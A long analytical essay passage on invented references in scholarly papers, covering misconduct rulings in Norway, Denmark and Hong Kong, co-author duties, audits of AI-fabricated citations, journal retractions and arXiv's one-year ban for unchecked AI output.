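When an invented reference turns up in a paper by several people, the need to correct the paper is separate from the question of whether any of them committed misconduct. Under section 8 of Norway's Research Ethics Act, which Granskingsutvalget quotes, a body that examines such a case must always decide whether the researcher committed misconduct, whether the institution's systems failed, and whether the work needs correction or withdrawal. In the supervisor's case, the commission found neither misconduct nor a system failure, but it still wanted corrected versions of both articles to replace the old ones.

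All the authors share the duty to correct a false reference, because it misleads readers whichever author supplied it, and any author who learns of it can write to the journal. But investigators have to judge misconduct individually, by asking what a particular researcher did and what that researcher knew or neglected.

A journal can act without finding out who was to blame. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published Christou, Raby and Lambert's *The examined institution*, an editorial on academic freedom by the journal's two editors and its deputy editor. At least nine of its 31 references named articles that do not exist, or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. The editorial paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but credited the passage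 to an article that Brendan Cantwell of Michigan State University never wrote. Retraction Watch noted that such references can be a sign of AI use but did not report that the authors had used AI.

The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for details to verify the references. It retracted the editorial on 12 November 2026 because their replies did not address its concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). It did not have to establish which of the three had supplied the references. Under ICMJE's fourth criterion, all three had a duty to see the questions resolved.

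A misconduct investigation would be much harder. Someone would have to work out which of the three authors supplied the false references and what the other two knew or should have noticed. They work at the University of Chester, Middlesex University in London and a nonprofit in California, so no single employer could examine all three.

### How closely a co-author must look

The Norwegian supervisor argued for a limited duty. In a joint letter to the institution, the supervisor and the candidate had written that the candidate was responsible for the parts with the errors. The supervisor had advised on the writing, the design of the methods section and the data collection. The supervisor argued that a co-author checks other people's references only to see that they follow the journal's style. The supervisor recalled that the institution's pro-rector for research, when asked, said they had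 never checked a co-author's references and that academia had no tradition of doing so. The supervisor also argued that these references gave no cause for suspicion because they named well-known researchers in the field.

The supervisor added that people fabricate to gain something, and that the authors had gained nothing from five invented references in an introduction. This argument is weak because an author who pastes in references without reading the works saves time, and because gross negligence does not require a motive.

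The institution's integrity committee had held that a co-author is responsible for the whole article, just as the first author is. The national commission began with the supervisor's two roles. A supervisor has overall responsibility for a doctoral project, and discussing a candidate's draft properly requires getting to know the text and its references. But the commission did not think a supervisor must catch every error in references that look right, and it found no sign that this supervisor had neglected supervisory duties.

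A supervisor who chooses to become a co-author also accepts the norms of authorship, since writing articles with a candidate is common but not an automatic part of supervising. The commission read ICMJE's fourth criterion broadly, as a strict duty of care. It started from the position that both authors answered for the whole work, even if the candidate had written the passages with the errors. It also held that being both supervisor and co-author demands more care than either role alone, particularly from an experienced researcher.

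The commission was less convincing about custom. It relied on the ICMJE recommendations to reject the claim that academics don't check each other's references. But the recommendations set out what authors should do, so they don't rebut the pro-rector's answer, which was evidence of what at least some authors do. A better reply is that custom does not excuse carelessness. The commission accepted that practice at the institution seemed to have departed from the norms, at least to some extent, and advised it to train its staff and make supervisors aware of their responsibilities as co-authors.

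The commission concluded that the supervisor had shown "a certain degree" of negligence. Five invented references in one article had given the supervisor more chances to notice a problem, though they looked plausible, which was somewhat mitigating. As in the candidate's case, these remarks did not decide the outcome.

In an earlier case, 2024/31, the commission had found a supervisor and co-author grossly negligent for missing plagiarism. It explained the different result by saying that the invented references were a less serious breach than the plagiarism, so it expected less of the supervisor in discovering them.

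One difficulty with this explanation is that co-authors have to decide how carefully to check before they know what is wrong. The commission's view makes more sense as a rule that authors should look hardest for the kinds of error that would do the most damage. But the effort a check takes also matters, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Anyone can search for a title in a couple of minutes, whereas a reader without text-matching software will usually notice copied text only if they know the source.

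After the complaint, the supervisor contacted the publisher and the journal's editors and took the lead in getting the errors corrected. The commission also counted this as a sign of responsibility for the errors, reasoning that someone with none would not be expected to help correct them. This confuses responsibility for an error with the duty to correct it, which ICMJE's fourth criterion also gives to co-authors who did nothing wrong. If correcting a paper counts as evidence of fault, cautious co-authors will avoid correcting papers. The commission made a stronger point when it added that, in correcting the articles, the supervisor had taken the responsibility that the two roles required.

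Plausible references can excuse a co-author only if the co-author has no special reason to doubt them. A paper on fertility in Hong Kong, published in *China Population and Development Studies* on 17 October 2025, tests this. A doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong was first author, and Paul Yip Siu-fai, a professor and associate dean there, was corresponding author, who deals with the journal. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reported that at least 20 of the 61 references appeared not to exist. One of them listed Yip himself as a co-author, according to The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*. The article, on delayed marriage, was not in the journal issue cited.

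Yip said that the lead author had used AI to help with the references without verifying them, and that he himself learned of this only after the allegations had spread online, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*. He may well not have known about the AI, but he was better placed than anyone to know whether he had written the article on delayed marriage, so reading the reference list might have been enough to raise a doubt. By the Norwegian commission's reasoning, 20 false references would also have given him far more chances to notice a problem than five.

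Even a small check would probably have caught the problem. If a co-author looks up five of the 61 references at random, and 20 of the 61 are invented, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (41 × 40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ≈ 0.87.

The check takes about ten minutes. If only one of the 61 references were invented, the check would find it just 8 per cent of the time. It catches the worst cases but misses most isolated errors, so it is a reasonable minimum for a co-author who did not write the text. Skipping it looks much worse when a third of the references are false than when only one is.

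### Dividing responsibility in advance

The Norwegian commission thought authors who want to depart from joint responsibility should agree on this in a way they can document. The candidate and the supervisor had no written agreement. The commission accepted that they shared an understanding of who had been responsible, "at least afterwards", and said this could suggest that the candidate alone was responsible for the invented references entering the text. It still found the supervisor partly responsible, because the supervisor had failed to discover them. A written agreement might therefore have helped the supervisor, but the stricter duty of a supervisor who is also a co-author would probably still have applied.

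The Danish grant application case of February 2025 shows how much the division of labour can matter (cases 2024-10 and 2024-11). The application had 20 partners. The outside consultancy was responsible for the whole application and for writing the introduction, which contained the eight invented references. The accused researchers had not contributed to the introduction, and nobody had asked them to. They had only reviewed the whole application, under their own internal guidelines.

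The Danish Board (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed) treated the references as fabrication but did not find the researchers at fault. It said it considered the nature and placement of the references, how the partners had organised the work, and in particular the consultancy's role and responsibility.

The partners in a grant application are not authors in ICMJE's sense, but the two cases can be compared. The Danish researchers could point to a division of labour in place while the application was being written, which made a firm responsible for the introduction. The Norwegian authors described theirs after a complaint. The supervisor had also helped write the articles, whereas the Danish researchers only reviewed the introduction.

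The Danish ruling is still uncomfortable because the Board found fabrication but nobody at fault. The consultancy was not among the accused, and the Board did not refer the case to a university as possible questionable practice, although it referred five other cases that way that year. The researchers' review also missed all eight references. A review can follow its guidelines fully and still miss fabricated references if the guidelines don't require anyone to look them up. If the ruling were a general rule, researchers could protect themselves by paying someone else to write the riskiest part of an application.

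The ruling probably doesn't go that far. The Board relied on several facts together, and a researcher who hired a firm to write an entire article and then signed it could not say that the text was outside their task. The ruling also doesn't help someone who leaves an introduction to a chatbot. A firm or a colleague can agree to take responsibility for a passage, but a chatbot cannot, so the person who used it remains responsible. Three months later, the Board held the Copenhagen professor responsible for his ten references.

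Written records of who did what can also have legal consequences. Danish doctoral candidates who include joint articles in a thesis may submit statements describing each co-author's contribution. In the case of the candidate whose statement misdescribed the division of work, the Board held that the statement was part of the same scientific product as the thesis and its articles (case 2025-07). The Board could therefore examine the statement as possible falsification, but it cleared the candidate.

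Praksisudvalget, a Danish university committee on questionable research practice, has stressed the need for clear agreements on roles and responsibilities when an author leaves a research group. Someone who has left may no longer see the drafts and may be easy to blame.

For invented references, a record that one author "wrote the introduction" is not enough, because it does not show whether anyone checked the sources. One person can check that 61 references exist in about two hours, at two minutes each. If three authors each check them, they spend six hours on the same work. If the authors instead agree that one of them will check and then confirm having done so, the others have a better reason for confidence than trust alone. A false confirmation would also help investigators find out who was at fault.

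### Blame for the junior author, or for nobody

On 17 December 2025 the University of Hong Kong announced that its investigation had confirmed AI-generated references to non-existent works in the fertility paper, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references* reported that the student co-author faces disciplinary proceedings under university rules, while Yip resigned as associate dean and from research-related roles and applied to have the paper retracted. He had apologised for both of them. The university also announced compulsory training and assessments on AI use for all its researchers.

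The university appears to have treated the student as having committed the breach and Yip as answerable for the paper, which fairly closely follows the distinction between misconduct and the duty to correct. Giving up senior posts is also a real loss for someone who says he didn't know about the AI. But a disciplinary record may harm a student who has no career yet more than losing an administrative post harms an established professor. The outcome also does not show whether anyone judged Yip's failure to notice, as the Norwegian commission judged the supervisor's.

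The journal's editors also had a chance to stop the paper. According to VnExpress, the publisher, Springer Nature, acknowledged in its retraction note that the editorial office had failed to verify the references. Robert Davison, an experienced journal editor at City University in Hong Kong, told The Star that enforcing journals' AI policies ultimately depends on editors, who must check reference lists carefully. But an editor's failure does not reduce an author's duty, because the journal relies on authors to have read what they cite.

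If every author were guilty of whatever any author did, investigators would not have to find out who had used the chatbot. Senior authors would have a strong reason to check the reference list, and those who take credit for a paper would share the risk. The objection is that misconduct requires personal fault. A statistician who analysed a trial correctly would be guilty because a colleague pasted three invented references into the introduction. Joint guilt would also discourage honesty, because a co-author who discovered an invented reference after publication would be reporting their own misconduct.

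Liability by contribution avoids this unfairness, but it can put the most risk on the person with the least experience and the least power to dispute a professor's account of who did what. The first author, often a doctoral student, may write most of the text and compile the references. The Norwegian rulings do not suggest that the supervisor put pressure on the candidate. Still, a candidate who depends on a supervisor to finish a doctorate is not in a strong position to refuse when asked to sign a joint letter with that supervisor accepting responsibility for the faulty passages.

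Holding authors responsible only for what they contributed can also leave nobody responsible. If two authors each say the other supplied the references, and the evidence is evenly balanced, the probability that each did it is one half. That does not meet the "more likely than not" standard and is well short of Norway's clear preponderance. With three equally likely authors, the probability is one third. The evidence may be this inconclusive whenever authors share a draft and nobody keeps the AI chat logs.

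A better approach is to judge each author on their own conduct, and to count a failure to make reasonable checks as part of that conduct. A committee can then ask whether each author looked at the references without knowing who pasted them in, and an author who made a sensible check is not guilty because somebody else cheated. The Norwegian commission's reasoning comes close to this. It started from joint responsibility, then adjusted what it expected of the supervisor to the authors' roles, the number of errors and how easy they were to see.

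This approach depends on a standard of fault that includes carelessness. The Danish and Norwegian standard, gross negligence, covers serious carelessness, so bodies there can find misconduct by a co-author who never checked the work. American investigators usually can't, because ORI's guidance requires evidence that the co-author personally knew of a risk of fabrication. Someone who doesn't know that a colleague used a chatbot can hardly be indifferent to what it might invent. A supervisor who knew that a student was getting references from a chatbot and asked no questions would have a much weaker defense. The HHS rules give universities no examples of cases in between.

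Even when authors are presumed jointly responsible, an institution may examine only those it employs. The Norwegian institution examined its two employees but not the third author of the first article, a professor abroad, although by ICMJE's criteria that professor was accountable for the same five invented references. The supervisor complained that the integrity committee had not contacted the third author before ruling. The third author later approached the dean to describe how the article had been written but, according to the supervisor, felt that these views were not welcome.

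## What retractions and corrections show

Misconduct bodies have ruled on only a handful of papers with invented references, but researchers who audit the literature have found thousands. Their audits show how common the problem is and how fast it has grown. Journals' retraction and correction records show that editors often take no action.

### Three ways to count invented references

A reference that nobody can trace may still be real. Authors misspell titles, databases leave out small journals, and software that reads references from a PDF can cut a title in the wrong place. Three large audits published in 2026 dealt with these ordinary errors in different ways.

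Maxim Topaz, the Columbia researcher whose own manuscript ended up with an invented source, published his audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Bove, his team checked 97 million references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and found more than 4,000 invented references in nearly 3,000 papers. Because the team counted individual references, a journal can in principle look up each affected paper. AI did not produce all of the invented references. The share of affected papers grew about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026, so if the 2023 rate is what would have occurred without AI, about 90 per cent of the affected papers in early 2026 were in excess of that rate. Some researchers were already using chatbots in 2023, so the true rate without AI was probably lower.

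Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, never decided whether any single reference was invented. They took 111 million references from four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which mainly hold preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), and a 10 per cent sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They then narrowed these down:

1. Software took the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases of scholarly works, where it found 95.1 per cent of them.
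2. A language model removed entries that were not academic works and repaired titles that the software had cut wrongly. This left 1.54 per cent unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear record there, or if several papers cited it.

The researchers compared the share of references still unmatched with the share before chatbots came into wide use. They attributed the earlier share to ordinary errors and counted the excess as invented references. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming that the trend held until December, they estimated 146,932 invented references in the four archives in 2025.

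The subtraction works only if ordinary errors stay equally common. If authors now cite more works that the databases have not yet listed, some of the excess references are real. But the method also misses some invented references. It accepts a title that several papers cite, so an invented reference that authors have copied from one another can pass as real. It also checks only titles, so a real title with made-up authors counts as a match. Zhao and colleagues think their total is very likely too low.

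*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes the third audit, which relied on manual checks. *Nature*'s news team worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. They randomly selected more than 4,000 publications from 2025, in equal numbers from five large publishers. Grounded AI had already learned which citation errors AI models typically make by using two models to write 20,000 artificial papers. It gave each real publication a risk score based on the number of seriously faulty references and how closely the faults resembled those errors.

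The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications themselves by following links, searching the web and looking through the archives of the journals cited. In 65, they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 cited only genuine works, and 13 were unclear, in some cases because they cited regional journals in other languages. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

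That estimate is rough. A few hundred more publications had some risk of invented references, but nobody checked them by hand. The sample also left out smaller publishers, which have less money for checks. Grounded AI has a commercial interest in the problem, and *Nature*'s owner is one of the five publishers, though the news team is editorially independent. The score selects papers whose errors look like AI errors, so it can't show that AI caused them. The manual checks show only that the works could not be found. Among the 100 worst scores, 22 were false alarms, so a software flag alone is not proof.

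### Why the totals disagree

The audits' counts for PubMed Central differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers posted there in August 2025 alone contained 8,140 invented references, about twice as many as Topaz's team found there over roughly three years. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of Zhao and colleagues' total for that month, which they scaled up from a sample.

Part of the explanation may be that a team calls a reference invented only when it is confident, so it leaves out the doubtful ones. A subtraction includes them, along with anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. The true number probably lies between the two.

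Audits that report the share of affected papers are easier to compare, and two smaller ones do this. Naddaf and Quill describe an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University's Data School studied more than 136,000 articles.

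| Audit | Papers examined | Year | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | Biomedical papers in PubMed Central | 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht | Scientific articles in most fields | 2026 | 1 in 200 |
| *Nature* and Grounded AI | Publications from five large publishers | 2025 | About 1 in 62 |
| Conference analysis | Accepted computer science papers | 2025 | About 1 in 38, counting suspected cases |

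Some of this spread reflects real differences between fields. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in computer science and the social sciences, where researchers also use AI for writing more than researchers in most other fields do.

### Whether the problem is fading

Every audit that covers several years shows a steep rise. In the Dutch study, the share of affected articles grew from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in 2026. Among the conference papers, the share grew from about 0.3 to 2.6 per cent in a single year. Zhao and colleagues date the start of the steepest growth to mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and suggest that it came with tools that search the web and assemble references automatically.

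In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The most direct evidence comes from two Stanford researchers. Queen and Zou's (2026) *The shelf life of LLM findings* retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 newer models. In one of the original studies, from 2023, two researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and could not find 55 per cent of the works it cited. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some models still do. Turner's (2026) post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the best current models' rate of invented references as at or approaching zero.

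Other tests are less encouraging, though they used older models. In Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57 per cent of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier versions. Demanding more references is not always safer either. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents, and stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references.

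These results are compatible with the audits, because the two measure different things. Queen and Zou tested what models write when someone asks for a literature review. The number of invented references in print also depends on how many researchers use AI, which tools they choose and how much they check. There is also a delay between writing and publication, so a paper that appears in early 2027 may contain references that its author collected from a chatbot in 2025. Topaz's figures stop in February 2026, so they don't cover papers written with the newest models.

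Existing fabricated references may also outlast the tools that produced them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist there only because papers cite them. If such an entry misleads an author who looked up the title, a committee would have good reason to call the mistake honest.

### What one or two invented references suggest

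Topaz found that the vast majority of affected papers contained only one or two invented references among several dozen. Bove takes this as a sign that most cases are unintentional. Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern and reject the idea that a few bad actors cause most of the problem. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points.

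The pattern fits authors who take some references from an AI tool and miss the false ones. Other evidence points to AI as the main cause. The increase followed the arrival of chatbots, and Zhao and colleagues found more untraceable references in fields and individual papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, though the correlation across fields is moderate (0.44). Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, attributes nearly all the invented references to general-purpose chatbots that write them from memory instead of looking them up. This is in some tension with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that search tools drove the increase, and the audits don't show which explanation is better.

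Authors who have spoken about their cases describe small slips. Several Dutch scientists told *De Groene Amsterdammer* that they had asked a chatbot an innocent question, such as whether they had overlooked an important source. One emeritus professor had more than 20 invented references in five recent articles and said he felt misled by search engines.

A low count of invented references is weak evidence that an author was careful. Suppose a chatbot invents one reference in 20, and each author takes ten references from it and checks none. About 40 per cent of the papers will contain at least one invented reference, and 97 per cent of those will contain only one or two. An author who checks most references and misses one can also publish a paper with just one. The count depends on how many references the tool supplied and how often it errs, as well as on how carefully the author checked them.

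Calling a fabrication "unintentional" also answers only part of the legal question, since neither recklessness nor gross negligence requires intent. The audits support the view that few authors set out to deceive, but they don't show whether an author knew that the tool invents references. Zhao and colleagues' figures can't be used against an individual, because their method estimates an excess across millions of references without identifying which ones are invented.

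Zhao and colleagues found that real scientists named in untraceable references had published 68.8 per cent more than those named in comparable real references. In the Norwegian case, the integrity committee held it against the authors that their invented references named real researchers. If AI did produce those references, the names are weak evidence of what the authors wanted readers to think, because models tend to supply prominent names.

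Small teams and less experienced authors have higher rates of such references. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained them had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. An inexperienced author is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a single author has no colleague who might notice it. A committee might therefore find them less at fault, although the Norwegian commission gave inexperience no weight.

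### How often journals act

When Topaz's team did its audit, journals had retracted only 1.6 per cent of the papers with invented references, or fewer than 50 of nearly 3,000.

This figure is low partly because the rate of fabrication rose so quickly that many of the affected papers were new, and journals need months to act. Taylor & Francis took about six months to retract the editorial by the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The figure also excludes corrections, which are more likely than retractions when an otherwise sound article has one bad reference. Even so, such a small share suggests that most journals had not noticed the problem in the papers they had published.

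Journals seem to catch more invented references before publication than after it, but the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the estimated invented references remained. This figure may overstate how often peer review and editing fail, because the sample included only preprints that a journal had accepted. If an editor rejected a manuscript because of its references, there was no published version to trace.

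Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's co-founder says its software flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work. Both findings can be true if journals that look for fake references catch many and other journals catch few.

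Preprint archives do less to catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists.

The Retraction Watch Database, the largest public record of retractions, can give only a partial count of retractions involving invented references. Its staff assign each retraction one or more reasons from a fixed list, mostly based on the journal's notice. The list has categories for problems with referencing and for computer-generated content, but both cover more than invented references. The referencing category may include a paper that fails to credit an earlier author, and the computer-generated content category may include a paper whose text came from a chatbot, even if all its references are real.

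A count of papers with both reasons would be a reasonable starting point, but it would miss cases where the notice gives only vague concerns about the article's reliability. It would also miss papers that journals corrected, because the database does not try to record corrections as fully as retractions. A rise in the count could therefore mean that authors are publishing more invented references, that journals are checking more carefully, or that journals are writing more candid notices. The audits are a better guide to how common the problem is.

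### Copilot at PNAS and a corrupted citation in dentistry

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper in May 2026, and PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary in July. The PNAS errors arose when Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot turned PubMed numbers into references. One of the commentary's figures was also AI-generated.

PubMed gives every article it lists a number, which contains no information about the author, title or journal. Software that looks up the number in PubMed can return the correct reference, but a language model that does not look it up may write a reference that has nothing to do with the article.

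If the numbers were correct, the authors had real works in mind and used the tool for a clerical task, which would help their defence as it would help Topaz's. But PubMed numbers are unusually easy to check, since anyone can type one into the database and compare the title, so a committee could see not checking them as more careless.

The generated figure would be harmless if it only illustrated an idea, but not if readers would take it for evidence. Either way, an editor who finds false references and a generated figure in one short article has reason to wonder how carefully its authors checked the rest.

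A similar error in the *International Dental Journal* led only to a correction. Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received a notice that a dentistry article had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the error in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. In March the journal corrected the reference to cite his preprint.

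Brett Duane, a co-author, said that ChatGPT had helped to identify possible references, which the authors had "all independently reviewed and verified". He called the faulty one "a corrupted citation" that somebody had inadvertently added while drafting, and said it did not affect the conclusions. Both statements can be true only if this reference escaped the check. A reader could still identify the real preprint behind it, so it is closer to a badly copied reference than to an invented one.

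A tool garbled references in both papers, but one journal retracted the commentary and the other corrected the dental article. The dental article had one bad reference that its authors could repair, while the commentary had more wrong with it. A journal can decide what to do based on how much of a paper is unsound, without settling how much its authors were to blame.

### Retract every paper or judge each one

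Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two paediatricians with long experience editing medical journals, want journals to retract every paper that contains an invented reference and to treat such cases as research misconduct. PLOS, the non-profit publisher of *PLOS ONE*, is among those who think the response should depend on the authors' intent and the error's effect.

The Bauchner and Rivara position has practical advantages. An editor can establish within minutes that a work does not exist, but may never learn why an author cited it. A rule that ignores the reason treats famous and unknown authors alike, and nobody can avoid it by inventing an excuse. It also gives authors a strong reason to check their references, since they could lose the paper over one false entry. Cabanac gives a reason to distrust the whole article, comparing a paper with invented references to "a plane flying with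 inexistent bolts". However, he does not want automatic retraction. He thinks publishers should promptly issue an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of a possible problem, and then decide whether to correct or retract.

Some Chinese journals have gone about as far as Bauchner and Rivara. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that the journal *Science Technology and Engineering* (科学技术与工程) announced on 10 October 2026 that forging references is serious academic misconduct. The journal will retract published papers that contain forged references and restrict future submissions from all their authors. Its definition of forging also covers listing many works without having read them and deliberately citing real works for claims they do not contain. The history journal *Shilin* (史林) forbids authors to use AI-generated references without verifying them, so failing to check is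 itself a breach.

The main objection to retracting every paper with a fabricated reference is that it would harm sound research. Suppose a clinical trial with 400 patients cites 40 references, and one in the introduction is fabricated. The fabrication doesn't affect the trial's results. If the journal retracts the paper, later reviews will probably leave the trial out, and doctors will lose evidence that patients took risks to provide. Deleting one sentence would have removed the only false information. If journals had retracted every paper Topaz's team found, they would have retracted nearly 3,000, most of them for one or two references.

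Retracting a paper is also a separate proposal from treating its invented references as misconduct, and the objections to the second are stronger. A journal may set its own conditions for what stays in print, but misconduct requires a degree of fault, which an invented reference alone doesn't establish. An editor who labels every case misconduct makes the same accusation against Topaz, whose tool altered a list he believed was finished, as against an author who deliberately made up 20 sources. The author's university might also later reject the journal's conclusion, as Norway's national commission rejected the integrity committee's finding.

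The approach PLOS favours avoids these results, but it requires editors to judge intent, mostly from the authors' letters. They can't search a hard drive or interview a doctoral student alone. Chris Graf, the research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have documented where the errors arose, for instance in a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. In those cases the publisher corrects the paper. More often, he says, such references reflect broader problems with the content. Authors who kept their drafts do better under this test, which is reasonable, but an honest author with poor records may do worse than a dishonest one with a tidy explanation.

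Editors are better placed to judge effect than intent. They can check whether the findings depend on the false reference, whether the claim is still supported without it and how many other references are false. Hosseini, Resnik's co-author, told Naddaf and Quill that a journal must publish a correction even when the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI. To keep sound trials in the literature without excusing the authors, a journal could decide between correction and retraction on effect alone and pass any suspicion about intent to their institution, which has the power to investigate it.

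### Why a retraction is weak evidence of misconduct

Editors retract a paper to warn readers not to rely on it. They need to be satisfied that the paper is unreliable, but they don't need to determine its writers' state of mind. Taylor & Francis retracted the higher education editorial without establishing which author had supplied the false references. Authors may also request a retraction, as Paul Yip did with the Hong Kong fertility paper. If investigators treated such a request as a sign of guilt, authors would have a reason not to make it.

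Retraction also depends heavily on luck. So few affected papers have been retracted that those few probably differ from the rest mainly because somebody happened to check them. Cabanac found the dental reference only because it named him. An author whose paper nobody has checked may have behaved worse than one whose paper was retracted.

How much a retraction reveals about fault depends on the journal's policy. Suppose 20 of 100 authors whose papers contain invented references were reckless, and journals retract 60 per cent of the reckless authors' papers and 40 per cent of the others'. Journals then retract 44 papers, 12 of them by reckless authors, so the chance that a retracted paper's author was reckless is 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for all 100. If journals followed Bauchner and Rivara and retracted all 100, the chance would stay at 20 per cent, and a retraction would reveal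 nothing about fault. Under a policy like PLOS's, a retraction would reveal more, but only as much as the editors had found out.

A finding of misconduct doesn't require a retraction either. The Danish Board found the Copenhagen professor guilty of misconduct when there was no published paper to retract.

A journal's file on a retraction can still help a university that investigates the case later. If the authors told the editor that Copilot had converted their PubMed numbers, the university's committee knows which tool they used and for what, which the Norwegian commission was unable to establish. It can also compare that account with the drafts and with what the authors say when their jobs are at stake.

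## Penalties that need no finding of misconduct

A retraction applies to a paper, but archives, funders and conferences can also penalise the people who wrote it. They don't need a misconduct case to do so, because each sets its own terms for posting papers, holding grants or presenting work. Lawyers call a penalty strict when it applies regardless of what the person knew or intended, and several penalties for unchecked AI output come close to that.

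### The arXiv ban

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban on the social media platform X. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model had written. His examples, as 404 Media quotes them, were:

- invented references;
- remarks that the model left in the text, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary;
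- placeholder data, as in a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

When the year is over, the authors can post only work that a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" has already accepted.

Dietterich also listed plagiarised content, bias and mistakes among the things authors are responsible for. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes the ban as covering everything on that list, but his announcement applies it only where there is proof that nobody checked the AI output. An ordinary mistake that a careful author could have made is not such proof.

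His examples prove different things. A leftover remark shows that a model wrote something and nobody read the passage afterwards. A note calling a table's numbers illustrative also shows that the numbers are probably made up. An invented reference shows that nobody looked the work up, but not that a model wrote it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". One untraceable reference in a list of 50 hardly meets that standard, although 20 in a list of 61 might.

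The ban is strict in that arXiv infers the failure to check from the error and does not have to show that the authors knew chatbots invent references. If Maxim Topaz had posted his manuscript on arXiv with the source that a polishing tool had added, he would have faced the same ban as someone who asked a chatbot to make up sources.

arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. According to Ha (2026), a moderator flags the paper and a section chair has to confirm the problem before arXiv imposes the ban. Dietterich told *Nature* that moderators will consider appeals. An author could presumably win one by showing that the cited work exists. Whether proof of an honest mistake would be enough is less clear, since the penalty does not depend on fault in the first place.

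The condition on later submissions is milder in practice than in the announcement. Sigurðsson says authors can request reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. It typically lifts all restrictions after three such submissions.

In June Tay pointed out that Dietterich had published the rule on X rather than on a formal arXiv page. arXiv has since updated its moderation policy, which now includes a cap on submissions from October 2026. The policy makes each author fully responsible for incorrect references that an AI tool produces, but it does not mention the one-year ban, and arXiv's code of conduct mentions only "a warning or suspension". Even if the ban enforces existing rules, as Sigurðsson believes, authors cannot learn what the penalty is from either page.

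There is no public count of the bans. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarising an October article in *Nature*, reported that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over invented references, but gave no number.

### Whom the ban reaches

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. Adding someone without their knowledge is a separate and graver matter, which Sigurðsson calls "a major academic misconduct" and which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned.

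Some physics papers have thousands of authors, and arXiv would not suspend them all. It would leave the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction, though arXiv might also suspend that person. Sigurðsson says that collaboration members have posted uncleared manuscripts several times, and that outsiders have added a collaboration's name without telling it.

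The exception is sensible, but it shows how much the general rule depends on convenience. A physicist in a team of 3,000 is responsible only for their own conduct, while a statistician in a team of four can be banned for a year because a colleague pasted in a fabricated reference, even if the four had agreed in writing that the colleague would check the list. arXiv could treat such an agreement like a collaboration's internal clearance, but it would then have to judge whether the agreement was genuine. A rule based only on the text avoids that inquiry.

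### Action against NIH grants

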